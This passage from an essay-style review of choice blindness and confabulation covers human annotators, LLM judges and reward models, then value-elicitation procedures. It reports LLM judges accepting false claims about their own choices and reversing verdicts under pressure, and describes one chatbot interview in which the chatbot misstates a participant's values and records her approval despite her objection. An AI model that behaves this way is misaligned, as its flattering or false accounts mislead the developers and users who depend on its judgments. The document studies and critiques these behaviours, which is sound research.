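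But even this gap may have another cause. Participants saw two competing answers in the final stage, but only their own when they wrote their arguments. Seeing a rival answer may help people find a mistake, no matter whose answer they think it is. In the second experiment, returning to a problem did not by itself improve people's answers, but the experiment did not test the effect of having two answers to compare.

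Another objection, raised in Discover magazine's article on the experiments, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, is that the participants kept in the analysis may not have been paying much attention. The analysis excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed the swap, and these people tended to be better at the problems. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the key problem correctly said they had noticed, compared with 41% of the others. Still, inattentive people would have had trouble telling good arguments from bad ones, and the remaining participants could tell them apart to some extent. Many of the excluded people may also have missed the swap, since only 32% of them identified which of the five problems had been changed, and guessing would give 20%.

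Trouche and colleagues used logic problems, which have correct answers. Questions about surveillance don't, so the results can't show that people would judge moral arguments better if they thought someone else had made them. But people may well be less critical of their own moral positions too. A hospital volunteer who believes a draft states her own position will probably look for reasons to agree with it. If she thought another volunteer had written it, she might ask who decides that a patient can no longer make use of the truth.

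### Why people give reasons instead of saying they don't know

None of these theories quite explains why so few people answer "I don't know". Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, argues that people feel they ought to know the reasons for their attitudes and want to have met that obligation. When they have no reason available, this desire leads them to overrate signs that they had one and overlook signs that they didn't.

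Keeling uses the moral survey as an example. Two participants had agreed that an action that might harm innocent people can still be permissible, and then had to explain why they disagreed with that claim. One answered, "No, no one should have to get hurt." Neither said that their parents had drummed the belief into them, which would have explained the belief without justifying it.

Keeling also responds to the simpler idea that people make up reasons to avoid embarrassment. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1989) asked people to think about the reasons for their attitudes and told them nobody would read what they wrote, but the participants still confabulated. People also seem to hold themselves to this standard more than they hold others to it. In a 2007 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, participants described a conflict with someone close to them and explained what each person had done.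 They gave more reasons for their own behaviour than outside observers did, and the observers more often mentioned causes such as a person's background. Keeling admits that nobody has tested directly whether the same is true of mistaken explanations of attitudes.

The wording of the question may also matter. Hall and colleagues write that they asked participants to explain the reasoning behind their ratings, and people asked for reasoning will naturally try to give some. Keeling replies that the people in Malle's study gave different kinds of explanation from the observers, even though both groups presumably answered the same question. Her theory explains why someone who has accepted a reversed answer goes on to defend it, but not why they accepted it without noticing the reversal.

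### Whether defending a view makes it one's own

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who defends a view in this way has made it hers. The dispute is about first-person authority, the special standing people normally give to someone's statements about her own mind. If a woman says she opposes surveillance, others need a good reason to contradict her.

Many philosophers treat confabulation as an error of self-knowledge. Jefferson, writing on confabulation and morality, holds that people who confabulate lack self-knowledge because they wrongly attribute past beliefs and emotions to themselves. Keeling reads the moral survey in a similar way and treats the participants' explanations as false because the participants did not hold the view they were explaining.

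This is clearly right about the past, since a woman who says why she marked "permitted" is explaining something she never did. But she may be saying that she favours surveillance now, and that could be true even though the record of her answer is false. Keeling acknowledges in a note that Hall and colleagues, and the philosopher Dominic Lopes, think the participants' attitudes may have changed. She replies that the participants would still be wrong about why they held the new attitude.

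Bortolotti further defends confabulators by arguing that shoppers in the stockings experiment sincerely reported and endorsed their choice, and that people can know their own attitudes without knowing what caused them. This defence is harder to extend to choice blindness, where people are wrong about the choice itself. Bortolotti sets that case aside in a note.

Bortolotti's account of the drawbacks of confabulation does apply to choice blindness. People who make up reasons often acquire further unsupported beliefs. In her example, a company director prefers a candidate because of an unconscious bias, explains that the candidate has more experience, and comes to believe it. Similarly, a participant who defends surveillance might persuade herself that it catches a lot of terrorists, and still believe this after learning that her answer had been reversed. Bortolotti also thinks confabulation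 has benefits, because it helps people see themselves as competent and coherent, which can make them better at pursuing their goals.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives a reason to think the defended view can belong to the person. A person asked whether she believes surveillance is wrong normally thinks about surveillance, not about herself. Her answer expresses a conclusion she has reached and takes responsibility for. On Moran's account, this gives her authority over her beliefs, even if she is poor at observing her own psychology. A participant who considers the case for surveillance and finds it sound would then have made up her mind, whatever answer she marked before.

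Drawing on the philosopher Victoria McGeer, Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) argue in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that people earn authority over what they say about themselves by living up to it, and that reaching a conclusion is not enough. In their example, a parent repeatedly and sincerely concludes that time with the children matters more than promotion but keeps working late, and eventually the parent's spouse stops listening. They call living up to what one says about oneself mindshaping, and contrast it with mindreading, in which a statement about oneself succeeds only if it correctly describes a state that already existed.

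Strijbos and de Bruin adapt the stockings experiment. A shopper picks the pair on the far right because of its position but says she prefers its knit. From then on she buys only stockings with that knit and recommends them to friends. When she learns why she made her original choice, she replies that the experiment made her notice the knit and that she has liked it ever since. They conclude that she has made her claim true and has authority over it from then on.

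De Bruin and Strijbos are more careful in a later paper, *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (2019), where they deny that later behaviour can make a false claim about the past true. They argue that the shopper has no authority over her original explanation, but gains authority over what she says about her taste once she begins to act on it. They also reject Bortolotti's appeal to sincere endorsement, because whether we can trust such reports is the point in dispute. For moral beliefs, such as the belief that discrimination is wrong, they expect a person's later actions to matter a lot.

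By that standard the election experiments give mixed results, since the Swedish voters partly followed through on the answers they had accepted and the voters in Buenos Aires did not. But a person's answers can also come to match a false record without any effort, if she has forgotten what she first said. Strijbos and de Bruin's example of the shopper is convincing partly because she pays attention to the knit, enjoys it and keeps choosing it.

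### A person who disowns the view

Suppose a woman marks 8 for forbidding surveillance and then argues well for permitting it. When the experimenter shows her how the slip of paper worked, she says that she never believed what she argued and that surveillance should be forbidden.

If confabulation is an error of self-knowledge, she was wrong about her view and has now corrected herself. Most people would say this, and it assumes that her second report is better than her first. She has just seen her original mark, so she may again be inferring her attitude from a record, as Bem would expect, though this time the record is true. She may also want to look consistent to someone who has just fooled her. If the experimenter had falsely told her that a real answer had been reversed, she might have disowned it just as firmly. Her correction is more convincing if it rests on something other than the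 record, such as a memory of why she marked 8.

On Moran's account, the view was the participant's own while she stood by it and stopped being hers when she withdrew it. This is not absurd, since people can change their minds twice in an afternoon. But she looked for reasons to permit surveillance because she believed she already favoured it. She meant to explain a decision she thought she had already made, not to make a new one. Her commitment is rather like a signature on a contract after someone has swapped one of the pages, and she can reasonably refuse to be bound by the new page.

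De Bruin and Strijbos would say that she has restored her authority by changing what she says about herself to fit the evidence. They call this downward self-regulation. In upward self-regulation, people change their behaviour to fit what they have said. Not everyone revises so readily. De Bruin and Strijbos quote a 2008 report by Johansson and colleagues on a choice blindness experiment with abstract patterns, in which some participants doubted that the researchers had switched the pictures at all. They predict that a video or a live demonstration would persuade such people.

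Another participant might see the same slip and say that, now she has thought about it, she does favour surveillance. Keeling could still say she was wrong about where her view came from, but would have little reason to deny that she holds it now. Before the debriefing, the two women would have given the same answer and much the same arguments, so only their reactions to the truth distinguish them. The hospital volunteer who approves a reconciled position may also give good reasons for it, but nobody will show her the draft the model could have written instead.

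## Annotators and AI judges told they chose the other response

Developers already train AI systems on large numbers of human choices between responses. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a choice blindness experiment on people making such choices, tested language models that do the same job, and measured how much wrong labels harm a model trained on them.

### How choices between two responses train a reward model

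An annotator is a person paid to judge AI outputs so that developers can use the judgments in training. Usually, the annotator reads a prompt and two AI responses and picks the better one. The developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which learns to give any response a numerical score.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−margin), where the margin is A's score minus B's. A margin of 0 means people would split evenly, and a margin of 2 means about 88% would pick A. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

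Finally, the developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Some skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same pairs, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes. Either way, the training data consists of pairs of responses, each labeled with the annotator's choice.

### Fifty people and 200 swapped responses

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic that covers helpfulness and harmlessness. After ten of the 20 choices, participants had to explain their choice in writing. They could no longer see both responses, only one under the words "You selected this response as the better one." On four of the ten trials, it was the response they had rejected.

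A manipulated trial counted as detected only if the participant wrote that this was not the response they had picked; criticising the response was not enough. Participants detected 18 of the 200 manipulated trials, or 9%. In a 2005 study using faces, participants detected 13% during the trial.

Thirty-nine participants accepted all four swaps, so the other 11 made all 18 detections. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate, 86.2% to 94.2%, treats the 200 trials as independent, but trials from the same person tend to have the same outcome. Allowing for this widens the margin of error from about four percentage points to five or six, which still leaves acceptance very common. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine more people described the swap although they had not objected to it during the task, so 20 participants (40%) showed some awareness. Some of the nine may have detected the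 swap covertly during the task.

Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they referred to.

| Category | What the justification referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The participant wrote that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| Recalled | Details of the response the participant had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Accepted | Details of the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
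| Generic | Nothing specific to either response, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu's "accepted" category is much narrower than failing to object, which covers the last three rows. In one "accepted" example, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant picked a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

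The 42 justifications in this category are the best candidates for confabulation. The recalled ones are harder to interpret. Wu thinks they show implicit memory, in which people who cannot identify the swap still draw on their original choice. Some participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or noticed the swap and defended their real choice anyway. None of the people who gave recalled justifications argued for a response they had rejected. When participants raised no objection and gave specific justifications, more of those justifications matched the original choice than the false one. In the moral survey, by contrast, participants who accepted a reversal usually argued for the reversed answer.

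Wu classified only the manipulated trials. Participants also wrote about 300 justifications for their real choices, and classifying those too would have shown how often a justification seems to describe the wrong response by accident. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how many of the 69 or the 42 were misclassified.

Language models did most of the sorting, with manual checks. Two of them agreed perfectly on which trials counted as detected, an easy judgment because it only requires finding an explicit objection. Tracing a vague justification to one of two similar responses is harder. A second group of three models audited the "accepted" category, and the audit led Wu to reclassify 13 trials, a lot compared with the final count of 42. Wu agrees that human checks of a sample would strengthen the result.

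The participants probably did not have strong preferences. They picked the response that HH-RLHF records as better only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building a preference dataset, reports that even trained annotators struggle with some pairs. Someone who picks between two mediocre answers about Venus has little reason to remember which one they chose.

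This makes the 91% a poor estimate of how often people would accept a false statement of their moral views. The participants were judging unfamiliar text written for someone else and had not stated a position of their own. People in the moral survey caught far more of the changes as they happened. Wu's experiment is also small, and nobody seems to have published a replication or a reply.

### Fifteen LLM judges and a false claim about their choice

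Many developers replace annotators with an LLM judge, a language model that compares the responses. Wu tested 15 of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each judge first picked a response and gave its reasons. Wu then sent one of three follow-up messages. The first calmly misstated the choice, such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the judge had picked B, and asked for an explanation. The second, a control, used the same words with the correct letter. The third stated the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the judge should reconsider.

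Wu also repeated the calm false claim with judges that had given only a letter in the first turn, without reasons.

| Follow-up message | How often judges went along with it |
|---|---|
| Calm false claim, after a choice with reasons | At most 1.5% in nine models, and between 4.1% and 33.0% in the other six |
| Calm false claim, after a bare choice | Significantly more often in four models and less often in one, while six models still corrected nearly every claim |
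| Open pressure to reconsider | Median of 91.4% across 13 models |

The pressure results leave out two models because a coding error had mixed the false claim into their messages.

The AI judges had an advantage over the human participants, who had to remember their choices. The judges' earlier answers were still in the text they received, so they could correct the false claim by rereading the conversation. This explains why most judges did so well, and so Wu describes their success as pattern matching. The judges who accepted the claim did so even though the text showed their actual choice.

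DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false claims about its choice when it had given reasons and 51.7% when it had given only a letter, although it could still read the letter. A model that has written several sentences in favour of B is probably less likely to accept a message saying it preferred A than one that has written only the letter. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasons makes blindness rise from near zero to over 50%, but this describes the worst case, and most of the 15 models did not become significantly easier to mislead.

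Wu reports that judges accepted false claims more readily when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the human label in HH-RLHF and weak if it did not, which does not measure how strongly a judge preferred its choice. On the "weak" trials, judges were therefore falsely told they had chosen the response that annotators preferred. Some may have accepted the claim because that response was better.

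The calm claim and the open pressure also test different things. A judge that accepts the calm claim has failed to correct a false statement about its own answer. Under open pressure, a judge may change its answer while still knowing what it first chose, because language models tend to go along with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The 91.4% is therefore evidence that judges give way under pressure, not that they lose track of their choices.

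Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found the same weakness at a lower rate when they had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge 100 pairs of responses. The verdicts hardly changed when the researchers asked again, but 49% reversed when a message argued for the response the judge had rejected. Appeals to the authority of outside experts worked better than reasons. In a further test, the researchers chose which response to argue for regardless of the judge's verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but moved towards the recommended response no more than when they were neutrally asked to reconsider. This suggests that a challenge can make a judge change its verdict without steering it towards a particular response.

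Changing the record itself comes closer to the experiments with people, whose own handwriting seemed to confirm the false answer. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) did this to 19 language models as they answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. The change made the words that followed less predictable in all 19 models, yet fewer than 0.1% of the answers stated that a word had been replaced. Answers that mentioned the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo or a joke.

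These explanations look a lot like confabulation, although it is unclear whether a language model can be sincere in the relevant sense. The models were also small enough to run on one graphics processor, and the altered sentences were nonsense, whereas a reversed moral statement still makes sense. Wu did not test what happens when someone changes the record of an LLM judge's choice and not just the description of it, but the result suggests that judges might do much worse.

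Making a judge commit to its evidence first may help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave LLM judges pairs of summaries and mislabelled which one a language model had written. The judges' verdicts and explanations shifted towards the labels. They shifted less when the judge had to write notes citing the source text and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them.

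### Why flipped labels barely change accuracy

In a third experiment, Wu tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random, and tested them on 8,552 other pairs.

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response annotators picked. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The average margin fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

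A little algebra explains most of this. Suppose annotators would pick A over B with probability *p*, and someone then flips a share *s* of the labels at random. The training data will now favour A with probability *p*′ = (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p*′ − ½ = (1 − 2*s*)(*p* − ½).

If *s* is below one half, *p*′ stays on the same side of one half as *p*. A reward model that learned these probabilities perfectly would still give the higher score to the right response in every pair, so its accuracy would not change, but its margins would shrink. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With 30% of the labels flipped, *p*′ is 0.62 and the margin is 0.49, about a third as large.

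The formula implies that the margin should halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped, and earlier for pairs on which annotators strongly agree. DeBERTa's 16.3% fits this, but Gemma's 32.6% does not, and the experiment cannot show why Gemma's margin took more flipped labels to halve. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, which is possible, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

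Real reward models learn imperfectly, so flipped labels also change some rankings. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy alone would not reveal most of them.

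When half the labels are flipped at random, the data contain no information about people's preferences, and DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing. The 4.5 points it lost when 30% were flipped are therefore about a quarter of its original advantage over guessing.

A smaller margin does no harm by itself. Halving every score, for example, would not change which response scores highest. To test whether the rankings had also become worse, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the best, and scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of this selection shrank as the share of flipped labels grew and disappeared at 50%. But the models trained on flipped labels still gave their own picks higher scores as the number of responses to choose from rose, so a developer who trusted those scores would think the selection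 was working.

This test measures quality against the model trained on unflipped labels, which favours models that resemble it, and no person judged the responses. The result at a 50% flip rate was inevitable because those labels carry no information about quality, so only the gradual loss at lower rates is informative.

Other researchers have also found that reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark after training with 25% random label noise, compared with 0.843 without it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a trend that persisted, with a slightly looser fit, after random noise had changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels.

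Label errors can do more damage when they aren't random. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward signal nearly disappeared in both models, but flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Wu connects this to choice blindness, since people and AI judges seem most likely to accept false feedback about close calls. That connection depends on whether false feedback changes labels.

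### Whether an undetected swap changes the label

Choice blindness did not flip any labels in Wu's human experiment, because participants chose a response before the software showed them the wrong one. If Wu had trained a reward model on all 1,000 choices, every label would have matched the response the participant picked, even for the 182 swaps (91%) that went undetected.

Wu writes that annotators who notice a swap but do not object "produce the same corrupted training signal" as those who miss it. This would be true only if the platform replaced the original label with the choice shown on the justification page. Wu acknowledges that ordinary annotation collects only the choice, and that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen.

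Wu could defend the argument in two ways. First, false feedback may influence an annotator's later choices, as it did when people rated faces again after a choice blindness task. This is plausible, but Wu gives no evidence that it happened to these annotators. Second, Wu could argue that people who fail to notice a swap never had a real preference, so the original label was useless too. But someone can forget a choice they made for good reasons. A weak preference is also useful to a reward model if it favors the better response more often than not, because training averages over many pairs.

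Showing people the same pair twice would better test whether their labels mean anything. Wu leaves this to future work, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar inconsistency in two existing datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would change some close verdicts too, so not all of this is due to inconsistency. Their finding still concerns the labels themselves, which Wu's swaps did not change. Moral labels may be especially unstable, since Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, argue that people's moral preferences often change over time.

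An interface can change labels if it influences people before they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to do this deliberately. Their participants learned the rules of a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. A person can judge a route by the points it collects or by how good the driver's decisions are, and these standards sometimes favour different routes. An algorithm that assumes one standard will learn the wrong preferences from people who use the other.

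The researchers steered participants towards one standard or the other in three ways. Showing the relevant score beside each route worked for both standards, in groups of about 40 people. Teaching people to calculate the score also worked for both, in groups of ten, though the training for one standard did not carry over to a new game. The third method changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved nine people slightly towards judging by points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly moved people towards another.

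Wu cites this study as evidence that simple changes of wording or display shift annotators' preferences. The evidence for display is good, but the effects of wording were small and inconsistent. Participants compared routes on a grid, not AI responses, and they knew exactly what earned points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the changes affected how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. People who compare moral positions have no scoring rule, so it would be harder to tell whether an interface had helped them express an existing view or created a new one.

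### When a later answer decides what counts

Choice blindness can affect training data when developers use something the annotator says after the first choice. *OSReward* (2026) is a benchmark for models that assess how well AI systems operate a computer. Three annotators judge each recording and explain their verdicts in writing, and senior reviewers consult the explanations when the annotators disagree. An annotator who defended a wrongly displayed verdict could mislead the reviewers. Other projects collect reasons without necessarily training on them. For example, the annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) wrote one or two sentences alongside each choice.

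Confirmation matters more directly in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of legal questions for testing reward models. Fixed rules or a language model score the candidate answers, and the benchmark keeps only the pairs where an annotator then agrees with the preference the scores imply. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reward models rank responses before annotators do, as initial guidance. In both cases, an annotator who goes along with a wrong ranking lets the error into the data. These annotators know that the ranking came from a machine, which may make them more critical of it than people who believe it is their own. Those working on the legal questions also have written criteria to check it against.

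Wu's experiment is most informative about whether annotators would catch errors in the record of their choices. Preference data can contain large errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that affected which response counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples and went unnoticed for months. Asking annotators to review their recorded choices may catch few errors, since Wu's participants objected to only 9% of the wrong ones.

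Annotators make a choice before anyone shows them a version of it, so a developer who doubts the confirmation can check the original. But the hospital volunteer's "yes" to a reconciled position replaces her earlier statements, because the draft was supposed to resolve a conflict in them. If she approves a draft that misstates her view, the error goes directly into the training material.

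## Value elicitation that asks people to confirm a reconciled position

Several research groups have built procedures that turn people's answers into a written position, but the procedures differ in whether and how they ask people to confirm it. Some let people rewrite the draft, some let them vote on it, and others turn the answers into rules for an AI without showing anyone the result. These differences determine where a misstated view could go uncorrected.

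### A chatbot that drafts a card of a person's values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a procedure called moral graph elicitation. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion that people use to make choices and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the wish for intimacy counts as a value. The researchers hoped that asking about such values would get past slogans like "Abortion is murder".

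They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and the third was about which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, then asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to at the time. It used their answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied, and 97% ended up with a card.

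In the interview the researchers publish in full, the chatbot asks, "Does this card accurately reflect what you value", and invites changes. This is a good question by the standards of the choice blindness experiments, because it prompts people to check the draft and gives them an easy way to reject it. The card also appears in the same chat as the participant's answers, so the participant can compare them.

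Even so, the published interview contains two misstatements by the chatbot that the participant, a Christian woman, did not correct. She began by saying that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. She later described a time in college when she had thought she was pregnant, and said she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot's next message told her that she reflects on the full outcomes of her decisions, and the chatbot repeated this one message later. It may have been describing how she decides now, since she had also said that her faith had matured, but she had not told it that she now decides this way.

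The second misstatement was in the card itself, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The woman agreed on condition that the user was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone, but she said she was still not satisfied. It then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

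The woman noticed this second error and objected every time the chatbot asked, but the procedure still recorded a yes. The chatbot's reassurance was also misleading, because the study was collecting values to guide a model that talks to everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues report that her value entered the shared collection, and they present the conversation as a success in which the chatbot found a personal value beneath an ideological first answer. But the card mentions neither abortion nor the sanctity of life, which was her first concern. One interview can't show how often this happens, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so they presumably did not think it was among their worst.

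### Cards written for someone else

Many participants did not see a card based on their own interview. The researchers wanted to identify people who shared a value, so the software compared each new card with the existing ones before showing it. If a language model judged that an existing card expressed the same value, the participant saw that card instead and said how well it represented them. About 485 people reached a card, but the final collection had 85 distinct values, so roughly 400 people probably got a card first written for somebody else.

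Of the people whose cards the software had merged in this way, 95% felt that the shared card represented them well. This step is the part of these procedures closest to the faces experiment, because software replaces one statement with another and asks the person to accept it. The researchers intended the replacement to be harmless and set strict rules for it, such as requiring that someone following one card pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other. If the model applied those rules well, 95% is about what we would expect. But the researchers do not report showing anyone a card that the model had judged to be different, so there is no rate to compare it with.

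The method reconciles different people's values at a later stage. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser. In one, someone who wanted to instil discipline comes to see that curiosity can do more to drive growth. When a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers recorded a link between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 links, and an algorithm designed for ranking web pages then picked the winning values for each situation.

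The stories could also introduce error, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants read an argument for each change but none against it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories may carry GPT-4's biases and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Participants could answer "no" or "not sure", which gives some protection.

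The paper gives two main approval figures. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes the same 89% as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because participants can think their value was placed fairly and still prefer it to the winner.

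People whose first answer sounded like a slogan felt as well represented as everyone else. The researchers take this as evidence that the interviews reached the values behind the slogans. That may be right, but the result would be the same if people approved a softened version of their view as readily as an accurate one, and Strandberg and colleagues found that American voters usually accepted softened versions of their own answers.

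The researchers left training a model on the graph to future work. They propose finding the winning card for each situation, then having annotators or a language model rate responses by how well they follow it.

### Two versions of the same person's view

In WeBuildAI, an older procedure that Lee and colleagues developed in 2019, participants expressed their views both by making choices and by writing rules. They then compared a model learned from their choices with the rules they had written, so the procedure did not depend on a single draft. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes the project as a set of workshops in which participants shaped how an algorithm would govern.

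A procedure like WeBuildAI would show the hospital volunteer her rule about lying next to a model of her judgments. The advantage is that she would see that the two conflict over the nurse and could decide for herself which to give up.

Even when people compare two versions, their view can still be misstated. A model learned from people's choices can misrepresent those choices, and most people find a model harder to check than a sentence. They may also defer to it because it came from their own answers. *The Right to AI* reports that people are more inclined to trust AI tools when they understand how and why those tools use certain data. In the experiments by Marchant and colleagues, people reported more switches when they had a reason to doubt the researchers. A procedure that earns people's trust may therefore make them less likely to object when it gets their view wrong.

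### Statements written for a group

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind that drafts a position for a small group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. A round takes about 15 minutes.

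1. About five participants each spend five minutes privately writing their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts, from what each participant wrote, how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several statements.
3. Participants rate and rank these statements, then write criticisms of the one that came top.
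4. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which participants rate and rank in turn.
5. Participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The rating question, "do you personally agree with this statement?", does not present the statement as the participant's own. Participants also knew that an algorithm had written it, so they had no false record of their own answers to trust.

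To compare the system with people, the researchers had one member of each of 75 groups write rival statements and paid a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Another 155 raters, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority view.

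People therefore preferred the machine's statements, though there was no sign that these were fairer summaries. This is unsurprising because the researchers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and people are more likely to endorse a statement if it is well written as well as if it is accurate.

Tessler and colleagues also checked the statements with software that places a text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. On this line, 96% of the group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in the group. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. These checks are useful for seeing whether the system favours a side, but they would not catch a missing condition, because a statement about religious belief could sit at almost the same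 point on the line with or without the words "only for Christians".

Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the sample. They might have done so only because they had put work into the revision. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the criticisms. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms. This is the best evidence in any of these projects that people can tell whether a draft took account of what they said, at least when they have another draft to compare it with.

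In a survey at the end of each round, participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds, they said that the final group opinion expressed their current view better than what they had originally written. If these percentages cover the same rounds, then in at least 26.9% of them (66.6 + 60.3 − 100) participants reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text to their own.

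An innocent explanation is that a paragraph written in five minutes may be a poor account of what someone thinks, and a careful statement drawn from five people's opinions may put it better. Some participants may also have changed their minds without realising it. Group members' ratings of the issues moved closer together, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points on average, while agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. The more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later rating followed the initial views of others in the group.

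Tessler and colleagues found no sign that a slant in the statements pushed people in one direction. They aimed to help people find common ground, so a change of view is not a failure. The change does matter if someone later uses the statement as a record of what the members thought, because members came to those views partly by reading it. The researchers also note that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, without agreeing with all of it.

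The system can misread people before they have seen any statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the Habermas Machine, warns that the model predicting people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. These participants can still criticise the statements they are shown. But the model may have misjudged how they would vote, so that the draft closest to their view lost the simulated vote without anyone knowing it had existed.

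### Procedures that do not show the final text to anyone

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had the public write and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on a reworded version of them. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who used an online platform called Polis to propose statements such as "AI should be respectful" and to vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements.

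The researchers divided participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chance of agreement in one group by the chance in the other, and kept those that scored at least 0.723. A statement would just about qualify if about 85% of each group agreed with it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). This keeps out rules that one side strongly rejects.

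After the vote, the researchers merged statements that seemed to express the same idea and turned each into an instruction for comparing two responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone can agree with the original statement and still want an AI to give the blunter of two answers when it is more useful. In the process that Huang and colleagues describe, participants do not see the new wording before training begins.

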